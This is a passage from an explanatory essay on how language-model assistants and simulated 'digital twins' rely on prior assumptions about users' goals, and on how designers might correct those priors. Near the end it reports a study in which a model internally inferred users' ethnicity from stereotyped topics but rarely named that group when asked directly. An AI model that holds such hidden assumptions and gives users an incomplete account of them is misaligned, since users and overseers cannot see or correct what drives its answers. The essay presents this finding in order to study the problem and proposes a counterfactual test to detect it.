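A strong prior saves most people a lot of time. Even the overconfident prior in the last row halves the average number of questions if the model is right about which goals are common. But a person with an unusual goal then has to answer 20 questions instead of 10, and if the model is wrong about most people, its prior is worse than none. If the prior puts 90% of its probability on the common goals instead of 99.9%, people with those goals answer only slightly more questions, while the others answer about seven fewer.

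In the tests of digital twins, the language model scored 0.734 for how closely its answers matched a person's when it had no information about her, compared with 0.629 for random answers. Adding her answers to more than 500 questions raised the score only to 0.748. Most of the improvement over random answers therefore came from the model's prior.

Peng and colleagues interpret the small second step as a sign that the prior is too strong. On average, the twins' answers were closer to those the model gave without personal information than to those of the people they were supposed to represent. The twins' answers also varied less than people's on 154 of 164 outcomes. Personal information helped the twins tell people apart, raising the average correlation with people's answers from 0.08 to 0.20, but that is still low. The twins were less accurate for people with less education or lower incomes,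 so the assistant's prior may fit these people worst, and they may most need it to learn from their answers.

The twins used in-context updating, so these results don't show that a learned prior would resist evidence in the same way if a program updated it using Bayes' rule. The prior would then affect only the starting point, and a designer could set its strength.

### Correcting the prior

A designer can reduce the model's influence by flattening the prior. BED-LLM gives all its surviving candidates equal weight, and Merker and colleagues' robot learned faster after they flattened its beliefs about features people had neglected. But flattening can't help with a goal the model rarely proposes, and it loses some of the time an accurate prior saves.

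It also leaves the model of human behaviour unchanged. In the oat milk example, equal priors would have made the inference worse. With β = 5, a single slip would have raised the probability of "brand A" to 99%, because only the prior in favour of "cheapest" kept it lower.

Replacing the prior with data works where the data exist. One example is the lookup table that beat the language models on values across countries, and *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas* proposes using the variation in survey answers to make simulated people more realistic. But even the lookup table was right about fewer than four people in ten, so a program shouldn't rely on it for long once the person has started answering. Surveys also cover religion and immigration far more often than everyday matters such as cake.

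Changing the model is less certain to help. Peng and colleagues tried several other models for their twins, including Gemini 3 Pro and Centaur, a version of Llama trained on data from psychology experiments. None did clearly better than GPT-4.1, and Centaur did worse. Bini and colleagues found that a short instruction to think like a rational investor made the model's choices modestly more rational, which is the wrong direction for predicting shoppers.

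Users can read and correct a prior written as sentences and numbers, as people did with the weights in Wojtowicz and colleagues' study, but they see the list of goals and not the assumptions that produced it. *Reading Between the Prompts* (2025) examined conversations in which users never mentioned their background but said things stereotypically associated with a group. When the topics were stereotypically Asian, a probe of the internal state of Gemma, a Google model, classified the user as Asian 98.8% of the time, compared with 7.4% without the stereotypes. When researchers asked models directly about the user's background, however, no more than 2% of the answers named the stereotyped group.

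The shopper may therefore learn very little by asking the assistant what it assumes about her. A designer could learn more by running the same conversation several times, each with a different name, dialect or chat history, and comparing the candidate goals and their probabilities. If the probability of "no dairy" drops from 40% to 5% when only the dialect changes, the assistant is relying on a stereotype, even if every goal on its list looks reasonable.
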